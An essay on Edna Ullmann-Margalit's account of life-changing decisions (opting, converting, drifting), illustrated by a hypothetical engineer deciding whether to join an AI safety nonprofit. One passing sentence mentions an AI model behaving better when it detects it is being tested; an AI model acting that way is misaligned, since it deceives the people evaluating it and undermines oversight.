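# Opting, converting and drifting: three ways of making life-changing decisions, and how people enter and leave AI safety work

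## Ordinary decisions and decisions that change the chooser

Decision theory is the study of how people should choose among options, given what they believe and want. Decision theorists usually treat those beliefs and wants as fixed during the choice. The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that some personal decisions, such as marrying or emigrating, are likely to change the chooser's core beliefs and values and are hard or impossible to undo. She called these big decisions, and described different ways of going through such a change, which she named opting, converting and drifting. Her distinctions also apply to careers, including AI safety work, which barely existed when she first wrote about them in the 1980s. AI safety work is paid or full-time research, policy or support work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI.

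Suppose that Nadia, a software engineer at a bank, is offered a one-year research contract at a small nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The job is in another city and pays two thirds of her current salary. The move and the pay cut would not be enough to make accepting it more than an ordinary job change. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* (1984/85) distinguishes big decisions mainly by whether they change the core of a person's beliefs and desires, and much less by whether they change style or standard of living. If Nadia accepts, nobody will be able to tell on her first day whether the decision was ordinary or big. If three years later she still wants roughly the same things (interesting problems, decent money, free weekends), it was ordinary, because it left her beliefs and values largely intact. If by then she judges her savings, her friendships and whether to have children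 by what she expects AI to do to the world, and cannot easily return to her earlier way of seeing things, it was big.

Career decisions can have this effect. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions*, the psychologist Shahar Hechtlinger names a big career change, along with emigration and parenthood, as a decision that can change what it is like to be a person. Ullmann-Margalit's examples include a young person with the talent to become either a concert pianist or a mathematician. These examples don't show how often a career change changes the person, and most job changes presumably don't.

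### The standard account of a rational choice

The usual rule for an ordinary decision is to maximize expected utility. A utility is a number for how much a person wants an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

Suppose Nadia sees two ways the contract could end. It could lead to a permanent research post, which she scores at 90, or lapse and send her back to software a year behind her peers, which she scores at 40. Staying at the bank scores 60. If she thinks the two endings are equally likely, the contract is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65, and she should take it. If she puts the chance of a permanent post at 30%, the contract is worth 55, and she should stay. The break-even chance is 40%. A friend who advises against the move may therefore share all of Nadia's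 values and disagree only about the chance of a permanent post, and evidence about the nonprofit's hiring could settle the argument.

Ullmann-Margalit takes her more general statement of the standard account from the social theorist Jon Elster, who set out the conditions for explaining an action as a rational choice. The action must be the best way of satisfying the person's full set of desires, given the person's beliefs. The beliefs must rest on evidence, and on the right amount of it. Beliefs and desires must each be internally consistent. Nadia would fail the evidence condition if she accepted because a friend was enthusiastic and never asked how many contractors the nonprofit had kept on. She would fail the consistency condition if she preferred research to software, software to teaching, and teaching to research. Elster's conditions don't require her desires to be good ones.

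Some critics think this standard is too crude even for everyday use. Schwartz and Schuldenfrei (2025) object in *Choose Wisely* that it oversimplifies by assuming people can quantify and compare different types of value. Nadia's score of 60, for example, combines her salary, her colleagues and her conscience into a single number. Ullmann-Margalit (2007) similarly argued in *Difficult Choices* that no choice is difficult in principle under rational choice theory, because a person who is maximizing some value faces a hard calculation at worst. But real people agonize over choices because their values clash.

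A difficult decision need not be a big one. Nadia could spend months torn between her parents and her conscience and end up as attached to both as before, or she could say yes in an afternoon and be a different person two years later. So Schwartz and Schuldenfrei's objection, if it is right, weakens the standard account for ordinary decisions but doesn't address the particular problem with big ones, which is that the scores themselves may change. Suppose that three years in the field would change Nadia's scores as follows, while the chance of a permanent post stays at 30%.

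| | Nadia's scores now | Her scores after three years in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Staying at the bank | 60 | 20 |
| Contract leads to a permanent post | 90 | 95 |
| Contract lapses, back to software | 40 | 15 |
| **Expected utility of taking the contract** | **55** | **39** |

Nadia should stay according to her present scores (60 against 55) but go according to her later scores (39 against 20). The two columns are not on a common scale, so totals can be compared only within a column. The arithmetic is correct both times, and each set of scores can be internally consistent. New information alone would not produce this result. If Nadia learned that the nonprofit was short of money, she would lower one probability and redo the sum with the same scores. Ullmann-Margalit called the beliefs and values against which we assess the rationality of a person's actions the "rationality base". A big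 decision replaces one base with another, and Ullmann-Margalit doubted that anyone could choose rationally between bases from inside the one they already had.

### Small, middle-sized and big decisions

Ullmann-Margalit compared decision theory to Newton's laws, which hold for middle-sized objects, while physicists need other laws for the very small and the very large. She suggested that decision theory fits middle-sized decisions and that decisions at either extreme may need separate treatment. In the Berlin essay of 1984/85, she wrote that one might think of the theory as relating to ordinary decisions. She added "and to them only" when she repeated the comparison in *Big Decisions* (2006).

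Grocery shopping illustrates the scale of decisions in the Oxford University Press blog's *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (2021). Taking one box of corn flakes from a row of identical boxes is a small decision. Planning the week's food is a middle-sized decision, in which the shopper has fairly stable tastes, a budget and some expectations about prices. A big decision would be to take on the preferences, beliefs and habits of a friend from another culture, so that the shopper came to want different things.

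Ullmann-Margalit classifies the size of a decision by the person's preferences among the options, not by its importance. A decision is small if those preferences are completely symmetrical, middle-sized if the person prefers some options to others and those preferences are stable, and big if the preferences are themselves likely to change. She admitted that it was unfair to call the first kind small, since some of them matter a good deal. Buying a house may be the most expensive thing a person ever does and still be a middle-sized decision. She also left out decisions that people take in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a judge's sentence or a statesman's decision to go to war, however grave.

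The comparison with physics fails in one respect. Physicists have worked-out theories for the extremes, and can recover Newton's laws from them as approximations. Ullmann-Margalit gave a fairly full account of small decisions, but for big ones she had only an argument that the existing theory falls short, not a theory to replace it.

### Picking and choosing

She had worked out that account with the American philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser in "Picking and Choosing" (1977), which appeared in *Rationality, Choice, and Morality*, an issue of Social Research that Morgenbesser guest-edited. The paper starts from a gap in the formal theory. Theorists rank options by preference, and where a person prefers neither of two options they add a relation of indifference, so that the ranking covers every pair. They usually stop there, but someone who is indifferent between two things may still have to take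 one of them.

Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser used the word "choosing" only for cases in which differences in a person's preferences determine what they take. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, quotes their definition and adds that life is also full of picking, which is taking one of several options without a reason to prefer it to the others. In a later example from Ullmann-Margalit, a guest is offered a bowl of candies that all look the same. The guest may take only one, and would rather have one than none. Leibniz had held that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice", since a choice needs a reason. The guest has no reason to prefer any particular candy, but she has a good reason to take one, and it would be silly to go without just because she can't find a reason to prefer one to the rest.

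Options can look the same to the person choosing and still differ in value. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, picks out three cases from the 1977 paper. A shopper choosing between cans of pickles on a supermarket shelf loses nothing whichever can she takes. A person choosing between two identical doors, one of which hides a treasure, faces enormously different outcomes but has no way to tell the doors apart. A traveler choosing between hotels probably has reasons to prefer one, but sensibly declines to spend an evening finding them. The doors are the most relevant case for careers. Nadia might find nothing to separate offers from two research groups, and the group she picks might shape how she thinks about AI from then on.

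According to Stone in *The Concept of Picking*, when reasons fail to single out an option, the agent falls back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. He distinguishes this from acting on a hunch and from tossing a coin, and concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. That seems right for the candies, where the guest can justify taking a candy, but not taking that particular one.

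Toward the end of their paper, Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser made the much bolder suggestion that picking may underlie "the very core of our being what we are". Ullmann-Margalit later argued for something close to this. Reasons always come from within some framework of beliefs and values, so nobody can use a framework's own reasons to justify adopting it. For example, a moral reason will not do much to answer a person who asks why she should be moral at all. Any chain of reasons would then start from something the person adopted without a reason.

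The guest at the candy bowl is indifferent between the candies, whereas a person deciding on a faith or a life's ambition usually feels a strong pull. But she lacks an ultimate justification for it. Ben-Menahem thinks the 1977 suggestion is the most important thing in the paper, but she rejects the argument for it. She objects that the argument treats a person's deepest beliefs as the axioms of a deductive system, though nobody's beliefs are that orderly. People revise their norms when they find that the norms lead to results they dislike, much as scientists revise a theory that keeps failing its tests. On her view, Nadia could have reasons, though fallible ones, even for changing her basic values. That is the more plausible picture of how people live, but the suggestion may still hold in particular cases, and the paper presents it only as a possibility.

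### From the Berlin essay to "Normal Rationality"

Ullmann-Margalit returned to the subject sooner than the thirty years Ben-Menahem gives. The Wissenschaftskolleg, an institute for advanced study in Berlin, printed "Opting" in its yearbook for 1984/85, and in a note Ullmann-Margalit traced some of it to conversations with Morgenbesser in Jerusalem the previous summer. That essay is mostly about opting, with about a page on drifting near the end. A new version, Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2005), has all three modes in its subtitle. The Hebrew University's center for the study of rationality issued it as a discussion paper that November. The article followed in 2006, dedicated to Morgenbesser, who had died in 2004. Oxford University Press reprinted it in 2017, along with "Picking and Choosing", in the collection "Normal Rationality". By then the philosopher L. A. Paul had brought the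 problem to a much wider readership with her book "Transformative Experience" (2014).

The three modes differ in what the person believes while the change is under way. Nadia would be opting if she took the contract believing that she had a real choice and that it was a big one. She would be converting if she knew her life was about to change in this way but did not believe she had any viable alternative. She would be drifting if she joined a reading group, then took a weekend course, then a part-time contract, and never saw that these decisions added up to a big change. She may also be doing none of these, because for many engineers taking a job at a safety nonprofit is an ordinary decision about work, pay and colleagues.

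### AI safety work and its size

In AI safety, technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study what goes on inside them and look for training methods that make them behave as intended. Policy staff draft rules and advise governments. Other people run organizations, make grants or train newcomers. These jobs are at AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes.

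The number of people who work on AI safety depends on whom one counts. Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, cites a 2025 analysis that arrived at 1,100 people. She thinks this is probably too low, since it covers only organizations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety, and estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks. For comparison, she notes that a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. But she based this on a rough estimate of staffing at the AI companies, which leaves out most of the nonprofits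 and institutes where someone like Nadia would be likely to start. A few thousand is the better guess for the whole field, though it is only one organization's estimate.

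## Opting: choosing knowingly between different future selves

A person who opts makes a big decision much as she would an ordinary one. She weighs the alternatives and expects reasons to settle the matter. Ullmann-Margalit defined opting by four conditions. The decision must transform the person's core and be irrevocable, which is true of any big decision. She must also be aware of what is at stake, and the option she rejects must keep a shadow presence in her life, meaning that it stays part of how she tells her own story.

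These conditions came from reflection, and they don't quite match what people usually mean by a big decision. In *An investigation of big life decisions*, the decision researcher Adrian Camilleri (2023) asked 62 people what makes a decision big and sorted their answers into ten elements. These included irreversibility, rarity, cost and effects on other people, but not a change in the chooser's own values.

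### A sharp break in beliefs and values

Ullmann-Margalit started with loose terms such as "future self" and "life project", then narrowed the first condition to a significant effect on both the person's beliefs and her utilities. Opting involves a sharper break than the small changes that come with every choice and add up as people grow older. She compared it to a gestalt switch, as when someone looking at a drawing of a vase suddenly sees two faces in the same lines. For Nadia, such a break would change how she arrives at her scores, including what she notices and what she counts as evidence, so many of them would shift at once.

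Careers rarely change anyone overnight, so whether choosing one counts as opting depends on how abrupt the break has to be. Ullmann-Margalit wrote only that it is "more or less abrupt". In *Transformative Choices* (2015), the philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes choices that transform a person through later events from choices that transform her in the making. Her example of the second kind is a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her wealth to volunteer as a doctor in a war zone, and who may be a different person once she has decided to go. Chang reads Ullmann-Margalit as concerned with the first kind. On that reading, the decision happens at one moment but the change can take years of new work and new colleagues, which is how a career would most likely change Nadia.

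Not every slow change fits this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how love can transform people gradually. No single smile, coffee or dinner makes much difference, but after some decades the couple want and notice different things than they used to. They never faced a decision they could have recognized as big, so they did not opt.

Ullmann-Margalit also left out turning points that come from outside, such as an accident, a death in the family, a stock market crash or a military draft. War may change a conscript and a volunteer equally, but only the volunteer could have opted for it. If the bank closed Nadia's department, losing her job might change her as much as leaving it would, but she would not have opted for that change. She might still opt when deciding what to do next. Decisions made in an official role don't count either. A director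 who shuts down a research program is not opting, though she might be if she resigned over it.

### What the person has to believe

The awareness condition requires a person to believe both that she faces a genuine choice between at least two viable alternatives and that the decision will affect her core and is irrevocable. Without the first belief she is converting, and without the second she is drifting.

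| | Believes she has a genuine choice between viable alternatives | Believes the decision is core-affecting and irrevocable |
|---|---|---|
| **Opting** | Yes | Yes |
| **Converting** | No | Yes |
| **Drifting** | Yes | No |

Ullmann-Margalit had no name for someone who doesn't think he is making a choice or that what he is doing might change him. A doctoral student could be in this position if his supervisor moves the whole laboratory into AI safety and he goes along. In everyday English he has drifted, but Ullmann-Margalit's drifters know that they are making decisions.

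To be opting, a person must hold these beliefs and the decision must actually be big. Someone who agonizes over a job that was unlikely to affect more than her commute is not opting, even if the decision feels momentous.

Ullmann-Margalit required only viable alternatives when she defined opting, but she wrote that converts do not see "equally viable" ones. Opting can't require equally viable alternatives. If Nadia compared the two jobs carefully and found the nonprofit clearly better, she would no longer see the bank as equally viable, and she would count as a convert just because she had found good reasons. It makes more sense to count an alternative as viable if the person could seriously see herself taking it.

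Opting and converting differ in what the person believes, so an onlooker may be unable to tell them apart. Two engineers could sign the same contract on the same day, one opting and the other converting. Ullmann-Margalit concluded that knowing someone has defected or immigrated is likewise not enough to tell which kind of case it is.

### The option not taken

A biographer could usually describe a person's ordinary decisions without mentioning the options she rejected. After opting, however, the rejected option belongs in the account, according to Ullmann-Margalit, and the person may use it as a yardstick for whether her life has gone well. Ten years on, Nadia might still compare her work at the nonprofit with the career she would have had at the bank.

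Ben-Menahem connects this shadow with ambivalence. She draws on the philosopher Hili Razinsky, who argues that being pulled toward different ways of life is a normal part of being rational. If so, Nadia's occasional longing for the bank need not mean that she chose badly or is confused about what she wants.

Ullmann-Margalit was unsure whether the shadow was a separate condition or a result of the other three, and it seems the weakest of the four. People also brood for years over decisions that aren't cases of opting, such as not buying a particular house. The shadow also appears only after the decision, so it can't help anyone work out beforehand whether they are opting.

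The rejected option affects the person differently in the two kinds of opting situation that Ullmann-Margalit described. In opting (A, B), the person chooses between two new lives. In opting (Yes, No), she chooses between a new life and the one she already has. Nadia's decision is a Yes-No decision. It would be an A-B decision if she had already resolved to leave the bank and was choosing between AI safety and medical school. Ullmann-Margalit pointed out that when a person says no, the life she stays in may not be quite what it was, because it now includes the option she refused. A Yes-No decision may therefore be less safe than it seems, even though the person knows what her present life is like. Ben-Menahem adds William James's point that such decisions are forced, since a person who does not decide to marry has in effect decided something just as momentous.

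There is some evidence that people remember what they have turned down. In his main study, Camilleri asked 658 American adults to describe the ten biggest decisions they had made, and 18.8% of those decisions were to keep things as they were. Of the 472 decisions about getting married, 83 were of this kind, usually decisions not to marry. Camilleri did not ask whether participants still judged their lives by what they had turned down.

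### Kings, pioneers and defectors

Ullmann-Margalit offered her examples tentatively and chose not to analyze them. Few of them clearly meet all four conditions.

Her first example was Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne in 1936 for the woman he loved, Wallis Simpson. She called the decision agonizing, which suggests that he thought he had a choice. His abdication broadcast is ambiguous about this. He said he had found it impossible to do his duty as king without Simpson's support, which sounds like a man with no alternative, but he also said the decision was his alone. The bigger doubt is whether his case meets the first condition. Abdicating changed his rank, his work and the country he lived in, but he did it because of something he already valued more than the crown, so it may have expressed his core values without changing them.

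The Zionist socialist pioneers who left for Palestine in the 1920s are a better example of opting, because part of what they wanted was to become the New Jews of their ideals. Even so, someone who gives up everything for an ideal has presumably lived with it for some time, so part of the change may have come before the journey.

Defectors from the Eastern bloc easily meet the condition of irrevocability, since going home could mean prison. It is less certain that defecting transformed them. A defector who had always despised the regime might hold the same beliefs in Munich as in Prague, and only gain the freedom to state them.

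A young person who could become either a concert pianist or a physicist faces an A-B decision, and it is easy to imagine her being haunted by the career she didn't choose. She can't reverse the decision later because the skills have to be built early. By forty, a physicist who stopped practicing at eighteen can no longer become a concert pianist, whatever she is willing to give up. But at eighteen she may not know that she is choosing between two different future selves. If she thinks she is only choosing a degree course, she lacks the second belief.

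The last group consists of Jews who became Christians to further a career, like the poet Heinrich Heine and the composer Gustav Mahler, or to improve their children's prospects, like Felix Mendelssohn's father Abraham. Ullmann-Margalit thought such cases may be ordinary decisions, and occasionally opting. Baptism is a religious conversion, but a man who gets baptized to remove an obstacle need not feel compelled by the new faith, or even believe it, and his desires may stay the same. An engineer could similarly join an AI safety team because it looks good on a résumé.

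### What makes a decision irrevocable

Ullmann-Margalit accepted that people can more or less reverse most of what they do by apologizing, paying compensation or going back to where they were, though this takes time, money or effort. Opting, however, means taking a road that "as from a certain point, is one way only". She gave two separate reasons for thinking it irreversible.

One reason to call a decision irrevocable is that going back may be too difficult, even where it is possible. This difficulty depends on laws, money and other people, so it can change while the chooser stays the same. After the communist governments fell in 1989, many defectors could visit or move home. If irrevocability depends on external obstacles, decisions that had been irrevocable for decades then stopped being so.

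The other ground is that if opting changes a person's inner core, going back on the decision may be conceptually meaningless, because the person who would have to return no longer exists. She can wish to be her old self again, but only as one may wish to be someone else, such as a Rothschild. Nadia might get her old job at the bank back, but she would no longer be the person who was content there.

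A note in *Big Decisions* makes this claim more modest than it sounds. Philosophers who discuss personal identity usually ask whether someone remains the same individual over time, but Ullmann-Margalit preferred to speak of "personality identity". After three years in the field, Nadia would still be the same individual, and only her personality would have been replaced. Unlike an individual who has ceased to exist, a set of beliefs and values can come back, at least roughly. People lose a religious faith and find it again, and Ben-Menahem mentions the many who became disillusioned with communism or with life on a kibbutz once they saw where their ideals had led. Such people cannot erase the years in between, and if they recover some of their earlier outlook, they do so through a second change. So the conceptual argument shows that nobody can return as if nothing had happened, but not that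 the new values are permanent.

The argument also creates a problem for the definition. If a change of core is enough to make a decision irrevocable, every decision that meets the first condition also meets the second, so the second is redundant. If "irrevocable" instead means hard to go back on, the second condition does add something, but then a decision can transform someone and still be reversible.

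Later writers tend to treat change of self and irreversibility as separate. Hechtlinger and her colleagues analyzed personal narratives, books, online forums and news articles about life-changing decisions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How people make life's biggest decisions* (2025), they identified five dimensions, including these two, and a decision can be high on some and low on others. Sunstein's *Deciding to Opt* (2023) gives becoming a monk, changing nationality, having a child and getting divorced as examples of opting. Of these, only having a child is strictly impossible to undo. A monk can leave the monastery, people can sometimes regain their old nationality, and divorced couples occasionally remarry. In Camilleri's survey, people tended to rank decisions as more important if they were harder to undo, but the correlation was only 0.17, so difficulty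 of undoing accounted for about 3% of the variation in rank. This evidence is indirect, because Camilleri measured importance and did not ask whether people's values had changed, but it suggests that a decision can matter a great deal to someone who could have backed out of it.

### Careers that people can leave

Starting a new job was the most common big decision in Camilleri's survey, and people can usually quit a job. If a decision counted as opting only when going back was prohibitively hard, hardly any career move would qualify. It seems better to require that the change in the person be hard to undo, and to treat how hard it is to leave the job as a separate question. Nadia could then opt for AI safety work even if she could resign with a month's notice and the bank would rehire her. By her later scores, the bank job would rank far below the nonprofit one, so she would not want to go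 back, and she would still rank it that low if the nonprofit closed and she had to return.

A decision can also be hard to reverse without changing the person's values. An engineer who has moved abroad on a visa tied to her employer may find it very hard to leave her job, but if she still has all the values she arrived with, her decision to take it was an ordinary one.

This also affects when the point of no return comes. If later events are what transform Nadia, as in Chang's reading, she could probably leave after a month as much the same person who signed the contract, but probably not after three years. When she opts, she knows that she will pass a point of no return, but she may not notice when she reaches it.

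## Can opting be rational?

Ullmann-Margalit argued that someone making one of their biggest decisions would fall short of what decision theorists mean by a rational choice, even if the high stakes led them to collect more evidence than usual and compare the alternatives more carefully.

### The argument from the rationality base

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an action is rational depends on the person's rationality base, the beliefs and values she has when she acts.
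2. Opting replaces that base with another.
3. The person cannot know beforehand what the new base will be.
4. Therefore nobody can show that a choice made from the old base is the best one.

Ullmann-Margalit imagined a model chooser who has consistent beliefs and desires, knows all the relevant facts, and considers what he expects to be like under each option. She granted that no one could do better. But some time after the decision he is a different person, whose beliefs and desires are again consistent but conflict with his old ones. When he decided, he could only apply considerations "from within the prison of his present rationality base".

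The conclusion doesn't quite follow. We normally judge a decision by what the person believed and wanted at the time. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain is forecast hasn't acted irrationally if the day turns out dry. By that standard the model chooser was rational, whatever he became later. The argument needs a further premise, that the choice should also be judged partly by the new base. This is plausible, because New Person will have to live with the result. Ullmann-Margalit came closer to saying so in 2006, when she wrote that the choice "straddles two discontinuous personalities" (quoted by Ben-Menahem). The replies to her differ mainly over how much weight to give the new base.

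Chang also has doubts about the first premise. If rationality depends only on what a person wants at the time, someone who wants to wreck all her other projects acts rationally in doing so. Elster's requirement of consistent desires would rule out some such cases, but probably not all.

How people actually make big decisions is a separate question. Ullmann-Margalit had heard of evidence that people take less care over them than over ordinary ones, though she didn't know how good it was. Some people she asked thought this was right, and that people should follow their instincts after some initial fact-finding. According to a note in *Big Decisions*, Phoebe Ellsworth was halfway through a balance sheet on whether to take a position at another university when she realized it wasn't coming out right and she would have to find more pluses for the other side. More recently, according to the Max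 Planck Institute for Human Development, Hechtlinger found that people often use simple strategies for their own life-changing decisions but recommend more complex ones to others.

A simple strategy can still be careful, and Ellsworth's balance sheet at least showed her what she wanted. But gut feelings reflect Old Person's values just as much as calculations do. If Nadia feels dismay when she imagines leaving the bank, she learns about her present values but not about the values she would have later.

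### Where the change takes place

People often change their minds in ways that decision theory can handle, so Ullmann-Margalit had to explain what is special about the change in opting. She distinguished three levels at which a rationality base can change.

| Level | What it contains | Nadia's case |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | The general principles, or canons, of rationality | "Maximize expected utility" |
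| **Middle** | The way a person organizes experience into beliefs and values | What she notices, and what she treats as evidence for what |
| **Ground floor** | Particular probabilities and utilities | A 30% chance of a permanent post, which she scores at 90 |

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn was interested in changes at the top level. He asked whether scientists could have rational grounds for moving to a theory that brings its own standards of rationality. Opting need not involve such a drastic change, since Nadia could maximize expected utility both before and after the move.

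Decision theorists already have methods for dealing with changes on the ground floor. The best known is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for revising probabilities. Suppose Nadia thinks she has a 50% chance of a permanent post if the nonprofit wins a large grant and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and that the grant could go either way. Her overall chance is then 30%. If a friend on the board hints that the grant is likely, and Nadia raises its probability to 80%, Jeffrey's rule gives:

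P(post) = P(post if grant) × P(grant) + P(post if no grant) × P(no grant) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42

This is above the 40% at which the contract became worth taking, so the hint reverses her decision. Her probability for the grant changed, and her other probabilities changed with it. Anyone who knew her old probabilities and her new one for the grant could have calculated the result.

The calculation works only because the 50% and the 10%, which describe how Nadia connects one fact with another, stay fixed. Ullmann-Margalit placed the change in opting at the middle level because she thought it disturbs many of these connections at once, leaving no fixed structure for working out the new probabilities. At the bank, Nadia might read that an AI model behaved better when it detected that it was being tested, and think of it as an odd software bug. Three years later, the same news might change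 her mind about a dozen other things, including whether to buy a house. Jeffrey's rule also applies only to beliefs, so it can't predict what she will come to value.

Ullmann-Margalit gave no evidence about how often people change in this way. Some engineers who move into safety research probably just come to like it more than they expected. The argument is weak in their case, because they keep most of their old outlook and could have predicted much of the change.

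### Changed values and unknown values

The argument combines two difficulties, which a small example can separate. Nadia's earlier scores and her later ones could not be added together because they were not on a common scale. Suppose for now that they are, and that she has only two options. Old Person values staying in software at 60 and safety research at 40. After the move, New Person values research at 80. If Nadia stays, her values don't change, so software remains at 60. Let *w* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that she gives to her old values:

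Research = 40*w* + 80(1 − *w*) = 80 − 40*w*

Research beats software only if *w* is below one half. Nadia knows exactly what she values now and what she would come to value, but she can't decide until she knows how much each should count. She would not find that out by learning more about the nonprofit or herself.

Now suppose she doesn't know what she would come to value. New Person might value research at 80 or at 10, with equal chances, which is 45 on average:

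Research = 40*w* + 45(1 − *w*) = 45 − 5*w*

This is never more than 45, so research is the worse choice at every *w*. Nadia should stay in software, and she doesn't have to decide how much each self should count. If she became 90% sure that the new value would be 80, her choice would again depend on *w*.

| What Nadia knows about New Person's value for research | Score for research | When it beats software at 60 |
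|---|---|---|
| It will be 80 | 80 − 40*w* | *w* below 0.5 |
| It will be 80 or 10, with equal chances | 45 − 5*w* | Never |
| It will be 80 (90% chance) or 10 (10% chance) | 73 − 33*w* | *w* below about 0.39 |

Changed values therefore raise the question of whose values should count. Decision theorists know how to handle unknown values using probabilities, so not knowing is a serious obstacle only if Nadia can't estimate them. If she can say only that the chance of an 80 is between 20% and 90%, research could be worth anything from 24 to 73 even when only New Person's values count, so she can't tell whether it is worth more than 60. Ullmann-Margalit thought the chooser couldn't foresee at all what the new outlook would be like, in which case Nadia couldn't even list 80 and 10 as the possibilities.

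That is probably too pessimistic, and one of Ullmann-Margalit's own examples counts against it. A note in *Big Decisions* describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become the "boring type" that his friends had become. He eventually had a child and became boring, as he had predicted, but he was happy. New Person approved of having preferences that Old Person had not wanted. The third premise is false in his case, because he foresaw how he would change. But it is still unclear whether he chose rightly, and Ullmann-Margalit asked on whose behalf anyone could answer.

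Other people's experience can also help. The 1984/85 essay held that people facing such a decision can hardly draw on others' experience, but another note in the 2006 version points out that marrying is rare in one person's life and common in the population. In the blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values change to fit the society they join. If something similar happens in careers, Nadia could learn a good deal about New Person by having lunch with the nonprofit's staff.

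L. A. Paul's argument starts from a different kind of ignorance. She holds that some experiences, such as having a child, are epistemically transformative, meaning that nobody can know what they are like without having them. A person who doesn't know what an experience would be like for her can't assign it a value, so she can't calculate expected utility, even if her preferences would stay the same. Paul's solution is to ask instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. Chang replies that people can often use testimony and similar past experiences to give an unfamiliar experience a rough value. Paul herself accepts that anyone can know that being eaten by a shark would be horrible. Chang also thinks that what an experience feels like is only a small part of what matters in such choices, since a parent chooses to bring up a child, not just to have the feelings of a parent.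 Both points seem right for careers. Nadia already knows what reading, programming and meetings are like, which make up most of a safety researcher's day, and she presumably also cares whether the work does any good.

### Letting Old Person decide

The simplest way to choose a weight is to set *w* at 1 and ignore New Person. Chang discusses two well-known cases in which this looks right. In one, Ulysses knows that the sirens' song will make him want to steer onto the rocks, so he has himself tied to the mast. He can disregard his later wishes because they will be mad.

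Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman is a harder case, because neither of his selves is mad. As a young socialist he wants his older, richer self to give his wealth to the peasants, but he expects to become a conservative who would rather keep it. He therefore signs a contract that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so. On Chang's reading, Parfit treats the young man as the real self. Chang also reports the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's objection that the arrangement forces the wife to wrong either her husband's younger self or his older one.

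The nobleman expects to become conservative whatever he signs, whereas Nadia's values will change only if she takes the contract. It would also be odd to call the engineer at the bank the real Nadia but not the later researcher, and Chang agrees that neither self need be more real than the other. Chang thinks that choosing by present preferences may be the default rule of rational choice, provided that those preferences take account of what one can learn about one's future preferences. If Nadia hears that most engineers who made the same move came to love the work, she might raise her rating of research from 40 to 65 and go, or leave it at 40 and stay. Chang accepts that someone who enjoys risk would probably respond more strongly to this news than someone cautious.

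This rule always gives Nadia an answer, and it doesn't require a common scale for her two selves. But Ullmann-Margalit's model chooser already followed it, since he took his expected future states into account. Ullmann-Margalit agreed that nobody could do better, but denied that this made the choice rational in the full sense. Suppose Nadia is sure that she would love research, but still rates it at 40 because she can't stand people who talk about AI all day. Under the rule, she should stay, and New Person never exists to object. That is acceptable if a rational choice only has to fit the chooser's present outlook, but not if it has to be the best choice for her life as a whole.

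Chang's other suggestion is a "master" utility function, made up of the preferences an ideal version of the person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. It could rank Old Person's preferences against New Person's, and so determine whether the man who became boring had chosen well. But Chang mentions it only as something a theory might include, and doesn't explain where the ideal self's values would come from. An idealized version of the engineer may still love free weekends, while an idealized version of the researcher may not. If both preferred the same life, that would settle the matter. If not, they would still disagree, despite being better informed. Nadia also can't consult either of them.

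### Dividing the decision among several selves

Pettigrew gives some weight to each of a person's past, present and future selves. In Open for Debate, he suggests thinking of the person as a group made up of these selves. The present self has the power to decide for the group, but will soon hand that power on. It owes something to future selves because they will live with the results, and perhaps something to past selves who made sacrifices for it. These duties limit how much weight each self can get, but don't settle the exact amounts.

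In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) discusses Aneri, who can become either a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values conformity slightly more than directing herself, but not enough to enjoy police work. She scores police work at 3 and conservation work at 5. She expects that joining the police would make her more conformist and that she would then score police work at 10. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self the rest, police work is worth 3α + 10(1 − α), which is more than conservation work's 5 if α is below 5/7. The calculation is the same as Nadia's, but the threshold is higher because Aneri would gain more from the change relative to what she gives up.

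In these sums, each future self scores only the life she actually leads. This is why Pettigrew rejects the common reasoning "I'll be glad I did it, so I'll do it". He imagines two menus. The first offers lemon sorbet, with a pill that makes people love sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The second offers chocolate ice cream, with a pill that makes people hate both desserts, but chocolate slightly less. Diners who choose the first menu will wish they had chocolate, while diners who choose the second will get the dessert they prefer. The first menu is still obviously better, because those diners love what they eat.

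Nadia should therefore be careful with testimony. A researcher who says she is glad she left software is judging both careers by her new values. Nadia needs to know how well researchers do by their own values and how well the people who stayed in software do by theirs.

Pettigrew still has to say how much weight a future self should get. In one of his examples, a pension scheme offers Fernando an irreversible arrangement to give 10% of his pension to effective charities. Fernando likes the idea now, but expects that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks he should sign. On his view, a future self gets less weight the further its values are from present ones, so if the retired Fernando cared more strongly about his children's inheritance, that would not by itself change the answer.

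In a post for OUPblog, Pettigrew himself pointed out that people who discount distant values will never choose anything they expect to change their values very much, so they will be stuck with roughly the values they have. He found this unwelcome because many outlooks very different from his own are reasonable.

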